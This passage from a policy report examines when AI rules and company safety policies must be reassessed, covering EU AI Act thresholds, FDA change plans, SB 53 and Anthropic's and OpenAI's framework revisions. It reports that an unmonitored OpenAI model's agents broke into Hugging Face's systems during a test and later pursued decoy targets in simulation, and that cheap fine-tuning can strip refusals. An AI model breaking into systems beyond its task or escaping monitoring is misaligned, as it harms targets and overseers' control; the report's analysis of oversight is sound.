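There is still a good case for using the threshold as a first filter, because a developer can estimate a model's compute before training starts, so a regulator can ask questions before the model exists. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises between the risk lawmakers care about and what anyone can measure. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using compute only to pick out models for a closer look, not to decide whether their risk is acceptable.

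As a filter, the presumption handles false alarms better than missed models. A provider that dislikes the extra duties has good reason to contest them, but little reason to draw attention to a powerful model that stays below the threshold. The Commission or its scientists would have to notice that model themselves. Reviewing each rebuttal also takes time that officials could spend looking for missed models. A second filter based on test results would help, and Article 51 allows the Commission to add one.

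### Repeal, promises and new names in the United States

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 also used a compute threshold. It required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which a president can do without a vote in Congress.

Suppose a developer's policy said that staff reported large training runs because President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required it. That reason disappeared when President Trump revoked the order, and the developer had to decide whether to continue voluntarily. If it had also wanted the government to have early warning of powerful models, it still had a reason to report. A repeal should therefore trigger an immediate check of every part of a policy that cites the repealed law, but the developer may decide to keep those parts. Lawyers also need to find out whether agencies had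 turned parts of the order into regulations, because those don't necessarily end with it.

Voluntary commitments can also affect a company's policy, even though they aren't law. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed one set of these, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Six of the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

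A trigger that refers only to new laws would miss both dates. The order of the dates also matters, because a company has to hire its auditor a month before the standards are due. The contract could commit both sides to revising the scope of the audit in February, and the company could schedule a review of its internal controls policy for the same time. If the standards are late, the review should still go ahead, since the company will by then have an auditor working without them.

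"Super Intelligence" in the accord's name means AI in general, not a system far more capable than people, as the term usually suggests. An executive order signed the same day directed federal agencies to use the new term but did not change the legal definition of AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). A system that was subject to a federal rule in August is still subject to it, so the new term is no reason to re-evaluate a policy.

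The change in terminology does affect the people who monitor the law. If a company's software searches government announcements for "artificial intelligence", it may now miss some of them, and someone should add the new term. A developer whose own policy uses "superintelligence" for a future, far more capable system should also define the word, or an employee may apply the policy's strictest rules to an ordinary chatbot.

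### Adaptable rules and legal certainty

Supporters of adaptable rules argue that a legislature can't keep up with AI. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends that regulators be able to revise compute thresholds quickly, and cites the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts as an example. Kolt and colleagues add that it may be too late to intervene effectively by the time anyone properly understands what a system can do. A regulator may therefore have to act on limited evidence and correct its rules later.

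*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment on California's law for frontier developers, describes this difficulty as an "evidence dilemma". Regulating early can entrench rules that don't work, but waiting can leave people exposed to serious risks. California makes developers disclose how they manage risks and lets public bodies check what they say, so that lawmakers have better evidence for later rules.

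Companies have to make plans before they know what the rules will be. A training run can take months, and the developer needs to know whether the finished model will carry extra duties. Frequent changes can also reward companies that don't prepare. When the EU postponed the high-risk duties, companies that had ignored the original deadline lost nothing, while those that had prepared for it had spent the money early and may be slower to prepare next time.

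Rules that officials can change easily are also easier to lobby against. Bertuzzi (2025), a journalist at the news service MLex, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher compute threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, so the proposal had technical merit. But when technical and commercial arguments support the same change, outsiders can't easily tell which persuaded the officials.

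Kolt and colleagues observe that laws that include ways to adapt don't specify what evidence should lead to a change. It is unclear, for example, what the EU would have to learn before it added a use to the high-risk list. They don't necessarily see this as a defect, because detailed rules can't anticipate every situation. That is a fair reason to leave lawmakers some discretion, but it is less helpful to a company, which can plan for a review date but can't tell what result to expect.

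The compute threshold has so far offered neither adaptability nor certainty. In July 2025 the Commission was preparing to brief national governments on its plans to update the figure. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reports that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update by April 2026, although governments and experts had urged one and tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. The figure was still 10²⁵ in September.

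Developers therefore have to comply with a threshold that many people expect to change, without knowing when or in which direction. They could plan more easily if the Commission set a fixed date each year for either changing the threshold or publishing its reasons for keeping it, even if the threshold then changed more often. The three months for objections would still give developers time to adjust.

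## Which changes does the law treat as requiring a new assessment?

The retailer can choose its own triggers, but companies that sell medical devices, hiring software or frontier models must also follow triggers set by lawmakers and regulators. Some of these legal triggers have little practical effect in December 2026. The EU's main reassessment duty doesn't apply to anything until December 2027, and American bank regulators have replaced their best-known guidance with a text they can't enforce.

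### Substantial modification of high-risk systems

Under the AI Act, a provider that wants to sell a high-risk AI system must first complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. *Article 43* requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed.

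*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, gives the example of a company that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its staff then add employees' performance reviews, use the software to decide on promotions and let it analyse video recordings. These changes are probably a substantial modification. The answer is less clear if the company only lowers the cut-off for its shortlist on the vendor's settings page, which changes who gets an interview but not the code or the training data.

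The Act's wording adds to the doubt. The definition covers changes that affect compliance, but Recital 128, in the explanatory text, refers to changes that "may affect" it, such as a new operating system. If every such update required a new assessment, providers would put off updates that make their systems safer. CERRE wants routine updates to stay outside the rule and asks the Commission for lists of examples. The Commission was still preparing its guidelines in June 2026. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that supported or contributed to CERRE's series, and they would benefit from a narrow reading. However, CERRE also suggests checking periodically whether many small updates have added up to a substantial modification.

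After a substantial modification, the provider must finish the new assessment before it puts the changed system on the market. The old version can stay in use. Under the EU's general guide to product rules, providers don't have to repeat tests on anything the change doesn't affect. DO-330 has a similar rule for aviation tools.

A customer who makes the modification becomes the provider and takes over the duties. The same happens if a customer turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one, as the retailer would by building a tool on its chatbot to rank job applicants. Under the European Union's Digital Omnibus, the original supplier must then provide technical documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing. The supplier can avoid these obligations by clearly stating in advance that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one.

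The EU postponed the requirements for high-risk systems but not the part of the Act that contains Article 43. The reassessment duty therefore formally applies already, but no system yet has to meet the requirements it refers to.

Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply will stay exempt until their design changes significantly. A provider that lawfully sells one copy in November 2027 can keep selling identical copies for years without an assessment, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This gives providers a reason to avoid redesigning old systems. For instance, a redesign that corrects a bias against older applicants could also make the system subject to every high-risk duty at once.

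The definition also requires a change to the system itself. COVID-19 changed the mix of patients in American hospitals, but the sepsis software stayed the same, so a similar shift in Europe would not be a substantial modification. The Act covers such cases through post-market monitoring, in which the provider collects evidence about the system in use and corrects any problems it finds.

Agents are harder to fit into the definition because they can take on tasks nobody assigned. Suppose an office assistant with access to a company's e-mail starts comparing job applicants while helping a manager plan interviews. Hiring is a high-risk use, but nobody decided to use the assistant for it. CERRE points out that the Act's rule on changes of purpose assumes someone made such a decision.

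### Approving changes in advance

The Act makes an exception for systems that keep learning after they go on sale. Changes that the provider specified at the first assessment and recorded in the technical documentation don't count as substantial modifications. The hiring software's vendor could plan to retrain it each year on new applications and state how far its accuracy for men and women may shift. A shift within that limit would not require a new assessment, but a larger one could.

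The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed procedure for medical devices. Congress wrote it into law in December 2022, and the FDA published its final guidance for AI devices two years later. The manufacturer applies for approval of a predetermined change control plan together with the device:

1. The manufacturer lists the specific changes it expects to make.
2. It writes a protocol for them, which covers the data, the method of retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how it will release updates and inform users.
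3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.
4. The FDA reviews the plan and can authorise it with the device.
5. Before each later update, the manufacturer checks that the change is on the list, follows the protocol and records the results. If the update passes, it can go on sale without a new application.

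Suppose a device marks suspected collapsed lungs on adults' chest X-rays. Its plan lets the manufacturer retrain the software for two more brands of X-ray machine. For each brand, the manufacturer must show at the usual 95% confidence level that the software finds more than 90% of collapsed lungs. The software finds 285 of 300 collapsed lungs on X-rays from the first brand. This result is consistent with a true rate of about 92% to 97%, so the manufacturer can release the update.

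On the second brand it finds 276 out of 300, or 92%, but the true rate could be as low as 88%. Although the change is on the list, it has failed, so the manufacturer can't release it under the plan.

Having the software mark suspected tumours as well would be outside the plan, however well it did so. For devices that reach the market through the FDA's most common route, a manufacturer must apply again if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change in intended use. The manufacturer must apply at least 90 days before it plans to sell the changed device and wait for clearance, but it can keep selling the authorised version in the meantime.

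A plan can cover only changes that the manufacturer can describe in advance. A company whose device relies on another firm's language model would struggle to describe them, because it doesn't know how the next version will differ.

An approved change to one system can also affect how well another works. CERRE describes a hospital in which one system estimates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to decide how closely to monitor them afterwards. Suppose a planned update reduces the number of patients the first system rates as high-risk from 20 in every 100 to 12. The other eight are then no longer monitored as closely. The new estimates may well be more accurate, but the second system's provider tested its alerts with the old ones. Neither system has undergone a substantial modification, and the hospital may be the only organisation able to see the combined effect.

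The hospital should also tell its doctors that fewer patients will now appear as high-risk. Ferrario and Hatherley's argument for telling users about important changes applies even when the law requires no new assessment.

### The one-third guideline for general-purpose models

General-purpose models don't go through a conformity assessment, so the Act has no approved version to compare a modified one against. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines use computation instead. As an indicative rule, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

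If training the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the limit is 1 × 10²⁵. A company that uses 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for further training becomes a provider, while one that uses 0.9 × 10²⁵ does not. The new provider's duties cover only its modification, so it can add to the original documentation rather than rewrite it. If the new model is in the systemic-risk class, the company must also notify the Commission within two weeks.

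Developers often keep their training compute secret. If a modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines set the limit at a third of a legal threshold instead. The limit is then a third of 10²⁵ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models. A company that uses 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to modify the model in the example is therefore well under the limit if it knows or can estimate the original figure, but over it otherwise.

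The guideline is easy to apply, but it can miss dangerous modifications. Further training on a small set of examples can remove much of a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, using a tiny fraction of the original computation. Small modifications can also add up. Three rounds of 0.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, each far below the limit, total 1.2 × 10²⁵. The modifier should therefore compare the total with the original model. Anthropic once measured gains from the last fully tested model for the same reason.

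A company that modifies a model only for its internal processes may be exempt. According to CERRE, this exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, processes essential to a product or service for others, or uses that affect people's rights. A back-office model could lose the exemption if a service for customers came to depend on it, even if nobody retrained it.

### Update duties in the EU Code of Practice

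The one-third test doesn't apply to developers that update their own models, because the Commission treats later versions from the same large training run as one model. Developers of models with systemic risk can instead follow the safety chapter of the EU's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Following the Code is voluntary, but the underlying legal duties are binding. The Digital Omnibus removed the Commission's power to give the Code general legal validity, and the European Parliament's research service notes that following it doesn't create the legal presumption of compliance that an official standard would.

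A developer that signs the Code must assess its safety framework every twelve months after releasing a model, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that the framework is inadequate or that staff aren't following it. These grounds include a serious incident, a safeguard that has become much less effective, and a major change in how the company develops models. The developer must then make any necessary update without undue delay, with a version number and an explanation of what changed and why. It must give the new version to the Commission's AI Office within five business days.

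The Code has separate rules for the model report, which explains why the developer considers a particular model's risks acceptable. The report must state the foreseeable conditions under which this explanation would no longer hold. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case had asked for staleness conditions of this kind. The developer must update the report if one of these conditions occurs or if something else materially undermines the explanation. Examples include new tools, more computation for answering, a change in how people use the model, and better test methods that cast doubt on earlier results.

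The deadline depends on the cause. If the developer deliberately changes the model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the new risk assessment and the report before releasing the change. If an outside event such as a new jailbreak undermines the report, the developer has a "reasonable" time to update it. The model can stay available in the meantime, but if the developer finds that the risks are no longer acceptable, it must act, for example by restricting or withdrawing the model.

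Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model hasn't changed, or if they will release a more capable one within a month. The first exception is questionable because, as the history of jailbreaks shows, evidence can become outdated while the model stays the same. A developer that relies on this exception still has to watch for outside events.

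### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Those with annual revenue above 500 million dollars must publish a safety framework, review it at least once a year and update it as appropriate. If a company makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

Material changes to the framework clearly include dropping a required test but not correcting a spelling mistake. The company can act on the new framework before anyone outside knows about it, because the 30 days start when the change is made. Under the Code, by contrast, a developer that deliberately changes a model must finish the new risk assessment first.

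SB 53 also requires a public report on each new frontier model, and on each "substantially modified" version of an old one, by the day of its release. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but large developers must explain in their frameworks how they decide. Outsiders can therefore compare a company's decision with its published method, though departures from a vague method will be hard to detect.

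In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a first step that has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. They think California still needs a stronger system for checking what companies say.

### Personal data and bank models

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment before using personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Under Article 35(11), the organisation must review its use of the data against that assessment "where necessary", and at least when the risk changes. This trigger is broader than substantial modification because the risk can change even if the system does not. For example, if researchers find a way to make customer-service agents reveal other customers' addresses, the risk increases for every shop that uses such an agent.

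However, the law's literal wording only requires the review to check whether the organisation is handling data as the assessment describes, so an organisation could pass while following an assessment that no longer makes sense. European data protection authorities take a broader view and advise organisations to reassess the risks regularly.

Suppose the retailer carried out an impact assessment in January because its agent scores customers for refund fraud. If the agent is later allowed to decide refunds without a clerk, a wrong score can cost a customer money before anyone checks it. The risk has changed, so the retailer must review the assessment. The article sets no deadline for the review, and the retailer can continue in the meantime. If the review finds a high risk that the retailer can't reduce, it must consult the data protection authority before going ahead.

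An outdated assessment can also cause errors in other documents. Under the Omnibus, organisations that must assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights can refer to parts of their data protection assessment instead of writing them again. An error in those parts then affects both assessments, so whoever updates one should check the other.

American bank guidance has become looser while most AI rules have become stricter. From 2011, guidance known as SR 11-7 called for banks to review each model at least once a year and to validate material changes. Three federal agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, which regulates national banks. The new guidance still covers validation and monitoring, but it sets no enforceable standards, and examiners won't criticise a bank for departing from it. The agencies expect it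 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance also leaves out generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". Rapid change is a reason to avoid detailed rules that would soon be out of date, but also a reason for banks to reassess such systems more often. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* reports that banks will have to resolve many of their concerns about AI agents themselves. In April the agencies planned to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI.

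A bank should check every policy that cites SR 11-7, as it should after any repeal. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists other texts the agencies withdrew on the same day, including a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering.

### Who decides whether a change counts?

The table compares the rules as they stand in December 2026.

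| Rule | Trigger | Who decides first | Deadline | What may continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems (no practical effect before December 2027) | Unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the purpose | Provider, or an outside body if it issued the certificate | Before the changed system goes on the market | Use of the old version |
| One-third guideline (not binding) | Modification takes over a third of the original training compute | Modifier | Two weeks to notify the Commission of a systemic-risk model | Use of the original model |
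| Code of Practice, framework (voluntary) | Grounds to doubt the framework, or twelve months | Developer | Update without undue delay | Use of existing models |
| Code of Practice, model report (voluntary) | Something undermines the case for acceptable risk, or six months for top models | Developer | Before releasing a deliberate change, otherwise a reasonable time | Use of the current version, if its risks remain acceptable |
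| FDA change plan | Significant change outside the plan | Manufacturer | New clearance before sale | Sale of the authorised version and updates within the plan |
| SB 53 | One year, a material change to the framework, or a substantially modified model | Developer | Yearly, 30 days, or day of release | Development and use |
| GDPR Article 35(11) | Change in risk | Organisation using the data | None | Use of the data, unless the authority must be consulted |
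| US bank guidance (not enforceable) | Left to the bank | Bank | None | Use of the model |

In almost every case, the organisation that would pay for a new assessment decides whether it needs one. It usually knows the most about the change, and no regulator could examine every software update in advance. But if its staff are unsure whether a change is substantial, they save time and money by deciding that it isn't.

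The AI Act has a partial exception for systems that need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to check them. Under *Annex VII*, the provider must tell the notified body about any change that could affect the system's compliance or purpose. The notified body then decides whether the system needs a new assessment or only a supplement to its certificate. The provider still decides which changes to report, although periodic audits, which can include new tests, may reveal some that it left out. Among the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately from regulated products, only biometric systems can currently need a notified body, so providers of hiring software, for example, assess their own systems.

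A provider can also avoid the question by deciding that its system isn't high-risk, for example because it only does preparatory work for a human decision. The provider must document its reasons, and authorities can ask to see them and overrule the provider. *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, by datalawgy, says that a sentence in the terms of service ruling out high-risk uses isn't enough if the provider's marketing encourages them.

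Documentation is the easiest remedy for biased decisions. A company that has to write down why a change wasn't substantial may think harder about that decision, and an investigator can later compare the reasons with what staff knew at the time. Records don't help when nobody noticed the change, and a well-documented decision can still be bad. Records are most useful when the company has to publish them, as SB 53 requires for material changes to a framework.

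Audits can find information missing from the records. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers who sign the Code must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that the process works. The people assigned these responsibilities may all work for the same employer, so outside checks are still necessary.

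The Omnibus lets the AI Office make such checks on certain systems, mainly those built on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group. The Office can inspect premises, order a company to keep its records and appoint outside auditors. It can also accept a company's binding promises in place of further proceedings, and reopen the case if it decides that a relevant fact has materially changed.

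Penalties make a wrong decision riskier, but their size matters. SB 53 allows fines of up to one million dollars per violation. A company with annual revenue of 500 million dollars takes in nearly ten million a week, so it is unlikely to delay a release to avoid such a fine. Under the AI Act, the maximum fine for a large company is at least 15 million euros, both for breaches of most duties on high-risk systems and for breaches by providers of general-purpose models. Even that may not deter a company that expects nobody to find out. If the authorities catch one violation in twenty, a fine of 15 million euros costs an average of 750,000 euros per violation, which could be less than the cost of a delay.

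The FDA's approach reduces the room for biased judgement because the manufacturer commits to a test before it has a result to defend. The retailer can do the same without a regulator. Its managing director could approve a rule letting the IT lead switch to a new model from the same supplier if the model gets no more than six of the 300 refund cases wrong and passes the checks on withdrawals and split refunds. The IT lead would run these tests while the old model was still available, and could deploy a new model the same day it passed.

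## What happens when a policy is used after it has stopped being valid?

Suppose the supplier replaces the retailer's model in April and the shop carries on as before. Customers see the same chat window whatever the reason, but the remedy depends on what went wrong. If the IT lead missed the notice, the shop needs someone who checks. If the IT lead reported the change the same day but the report is still unread in the managing director's inbox, the shop needs a deadline with consequences. If the director read the report but changed the clause to count only "major" model changes, to avoid blocking the agent's refunds in a busy month, the shop needs a limit on who may rewrite the clause.

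### Nobody notices

OpenAI probably had the means to stop the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the incident. But the model was unreleased, and nobody was monitoring it. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, explained that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

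On 18 August 2026, OpenAI described the gap in general terms. It had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, mainly the internal use of its frontier models and their reinforcement learning runs, and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. Staff could follow this risk-based rule exactly and still leave a dangerous run unmonitored, because the rule depended on someone's estimate of what a model could do. They would not have learned from a changelog or a new law that the estimate was out of date.

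A test might have revealed the problem. OpenAI later recreated the hardest tasks from the cybersecurity test in a simulation, with decoys in place of real targets. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went after the decoys in 56% of the tests. OpenAI designed this simulation with the incident in mind, so the idea may have been less obvious beforehand than it seems now. Under the company's new monitoring rule, staff no longer choose which training runs to watch above a set level of capability, so monitoring depends less on their estimates of risk. Similarly, a shop that audits only the refunds its clerks find suspicious depends on their suspicions being up to date, which it could avoid by auditing a random sample.

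### Somebody notices, but the policy stays

Outdated policies often remain in place even after people recognise that they are outdated. Gupta (2024) gives several reasons in *Three Strategies for Responsible AI Practitioners to Avoid Zombie Policies*: changing a policy takes effort and money, some people benefit from the old one, and whoever introduced it may fear losing face.

The effort that went into the old policy is a bad reason to keep it. The effort of replacing it does matter, though, and it falls on a few busy people this month, while the benefit is spread over the year. At the shop, the director who chose the 100-euro limit would also have to admit that nobody can now justify it. Gupta recommends making policy review a standing agenda item every quarter or half-year. This makes the policy harder to forget and less embarrassing to discuss, because nobody has to accuse a colleague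 of a mistake to bring it up.

Gupta calls a policy a zombie if it is outdated, ineffective and discredited. An organisation shouldn't wait for all three. In July the retailer's policy is plainly outdated, but nobody has shown that it fails, and by the time somebody does, customers will already have been harmed.

Unclear ownership is another cause. On paper, OpenAI has a clear chain of responsibility for its Preparedness Framework: an internal safety group makes recommendations, company leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Yet the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Outsiders can't settle the matter from the chain of responsibility, because it shows who makes decisions but not who does the daily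 work of noticing that one is due.

OpenAI has also spent months using a framework that it said in August it would revise. Most of the text dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks after that announcement, OpenAI used the existing framework to judge that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, explains how the company contains, tests and monitors its models, but as of early December the latest version of the framework still seemed to be the one from April 2025.

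This is less alarming than it sounds, because OpenAI changed its practice before changing its document. Work on Astra had to meet new isolation and monitoring requirements that the company introduced after the incident. The outdated document is mainly a problem for outsiders. Anyone who checks OpenAI's conduct against the published framework is using a weaker standard than the one the company says it applies, and may not notice if OpenAI later drops the extra requirements.

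Anthropic's three-day delay, which it disclosed in October 2024, was a much smaller lapse. The company found the delay in the first review of its own compliance, and said it had used the time to improve the tests and that the risk was minimal. This is plausible, because if models improve fourfold every six months, they improve by about 2% in three days. The disclosure probably did more good than the delay did harm, since outsiders were unlikely to discover the delay themselves.

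A policy can also stay in force while the people responsible for it are trying to replace it. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (February 2026), Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's current framework, wrote that he had pushed for the change for about a year. During that year, Anthropic published *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" that could cause catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. An internal disagreement doesn't make a policy invalid, and no company can publish all of its disagreements, but Anthropic could easily have noted that this commitment was under review, and some readers would then have relied on it less.

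### A clean audit of an old policy

Suppose an auditor visits the retailer in July and picks 50 refunds at random. A clerk approved every one, and none exceeds 100 euros. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that staff break these rules for less than about 6% of refunds.

The auditor's conclusion that the policy was followed is sound, but it doesn't show whether the refunds were right, because management tested a different model from the one that proposed them. When the auditor writes "compliant", the managing director, the insurer and next year's auditor may all take this to mean "safe".

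Staff draw the same conclusion. A clerk who knows that management tested the agent and that the audit was clean has less reason to read each proposal closely, so more wrong refunds can get through even if the agent makes no more mistakes than before. Gupta notes that outdated training can also leave staff with the wrong idea of what they are responsible for.

The same can happen with a frontier developer. According to GovAI, an outside party checks every year whether Anthropic has kept the main procedural commitments in its framework, including publishing risk reports. A company could pass such a check by publishing every report on time, even if one of them concluded that the risk was too high.

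Auditors can avoid most of this confusion if, before looking at any refunds, they ask for the date of the last re-evaluation, a list of the triggers since then, and the name of the current model. If the shop can't answer, the auditor should report that staff followed the rules but nobody knows whether the rules still make sense.

### Anthropic's version 3.0

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy that contained its best-known pledge. Earlier versions implied that the company would pause if it couldn't keep the risks of its models acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) no longer implies this.

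GovAI reports that, in place of the pledge, Anthropic will keep its existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse whatever its rivals do. Anthropic turned more demanding measures, such as security strong enough to stop a hostile government from stealing a model, into recommendations for the whole industry. It will go further if other companies do, or if it has a clear lead. It also introduced public risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals, which it doesn't treat as hard commitments.

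Critics charge that Anthropic dropped its commitments just as they were about to become a burden. The blogger thezvi says in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises that many people had relied on for important decisions. On this view, fixed safety levels were valuable because they forced Anthropic to take an agreed step even when it became burdensome, or admit that it hadn't. The new version calls for a strong argument that risks are under control, but Anthropic judges that argument itself. It needs no one else's agreement for a release, except in special cases that require the board's. Thezvi also finds no rule for what may be the most likely situation, in which a close rival has worse safeguards and Anthropic has no clear lead.

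The timing supports the critics on at least one point. Earlier that month, Anthropic had conceded that it was becoming harder to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. Under version 2.2, the company would have had to make a written case that it had reduced the risks of a model with that ability to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 dropped both this threshold and the promise of a written case, and kept only a higher threshold, for models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic could have been abandoning a commitment as it began to constrain the company, or honestly fixing a threshold that nobody could measure.

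Anthropic replies that its thresholds proved far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue that the risk is low, but passing them isn't good evidence that the risk is high. It supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were unclear. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

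The policy's other main argument is that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, this "could result in a world that is less safe". Anthropic adds that no company could meet some of the highest requirements alone, citing a RAND report that calls the top level of security for model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the old structure and defined the highest safety levels to be easy to reach, but it says this would have undermined the policy's purpose. It deserves some credit for rejecting that option, because outsiders would have found a quiet redefinition much harder to spot.

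Ambiguous evidence justifies only part of Anthropic's decision. Under Version 2.2, the company already had to treat a model with unclear results as having crossed the threshold unless it could show otherwise, and Anthropic says it took this precaution with biological risks. Ambiguity did defeat another of its aims, since unclear evidence was unlikely to persuade governments and other companies to act. But it doesn't explain why Anthropic should stop binding itself, and for that the decision relies on the argument about rivals.

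The argument about rivals is serious but hard to check. It depends on who is close behind and how careless they are, and Anthropic profits if the answer is that it must keep going. The old policy also had an exception for this situation. In 2023 the exception applied only in an "extreme emergency". The October 2024 version broadened it so that Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have urged the US government to regulate AI.

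So the company could have kept the pledge and used the exception when needed. GovAI prefers the open change, because the exception would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its own model added little danger. The old rule similarly gave staff a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could lead to enormous costs. These are good points, but to use the exception Anthropic would have had to show that a particular rival was about to cross a particular line, and it could delete the pledge without showing that.

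### Learning or evasion?

An honest revision and a convenient one can have exactly the same wording, so the evidence has to come from somewhere else.

It helps to check whether a limit was changed before or after the test results arrived. The retailer's new model made nine errors in its test, so its true error rate could be as high as 5.6%, and management accepts only 5%. The model would have passed fairly in April if the director had raised the limit to 6% in February and written down why, but raising it on the afternoon the results arrive makes the test pointless.

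The reason for a change must also justify its size. A test that was three days late might justify a week's grace, but not the three extra months that Anthropic gave itself. Anthropic's wish to avoid rushed tests could justify three months, but only if the extra time produced better tests.

A company can also state in advance what would change its mind. Anthropic's original policy depended on the hope that its thresholds would help build agreement about the risks and that governments would act. Suppose it had written this down as an assumption, with a date by which at least one major government should have required strong safeguards. When the date passed, Anthropic would have had to re-evaluate the pledge in public, perhaps long before its models came near the next threshold. Because Anthropic instead re-evaluated the pledge when its models were already near that threshold, its conclusion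 is harder to believe, even if it is correct.

For a while after revising a rule, a company could publish what the old rule would have required. Anthropic, for example, could add a page to each risk report on whether its newest model would have crossed the old research threshold, without promising to act on the result. Readers could then see whether the change had made any difference yet.

A company's later actions are also evidence of why it changed its policy. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of its directors, the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the choice of reviewers. At the end of November, it paused the general release of new advanced models, although its policy no longer contained the old pledge. A company that only wanted the freedom to release models would be unlikely to have done either. But Anthropic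 chose this pause and can choose to end it, which is what the critics object to. Version 3.0 was probably both a repair of some thresholds that didn't work and a retreat from a pledge that had become too burdensome.

OpenAI had already loosened its rules to take competitors into account. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 the company said it would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI relied on its safeguards rather than this provision when it released Astra, so the provision remains untested.

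### What should apply in the meantime?

A re-evaluation takes time even when everyone acts in good faith, and the fallback rule determines who bears the risk in the meantime. This table shows invented costs for a two-week re-evaluation at the shop after a possible problem with the new model.

| Fallback rule | What the shop does | Cost if the alarm was false (euros) | Cost if the problem was real (euros) |
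|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Staff answer every customer themselves | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Restrict to the last approved configuration | The shop pays extra to go back to the January model | 800 | 1,000 |
| Continue with extra checks | A second clerk reads every proposal | 500 | 2,000 |
| Continue unchanged | Nothing | 0 | 6,000 |

The best choice depends on how likely the problem is to be real. With these figures, carrying on unchanged is cheapest if the chance is below about 11%, extra checks are cheapest between 11% and 23%, and going back to the January model is cheapest above 23%. If one alarm in six is justified, extra checks cost an average of 750 euros per alarm and going back to the January model costs about 830. The difference is small, so the shop could reasonably choose whichever of the two it can start sooner.

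Suppose instead that the agent can pay out money by itself, so that a real problem costs 60,000 euros if the shop does nothing and 20,000 if it adds extra checks. Going back to the January model is then the cheapest option when the chance of a real problem exceeds about 1.6%. If ignoring a real problem would be very expensive, it can make sense for a company to act on an alarm even when the alarm is probably false.

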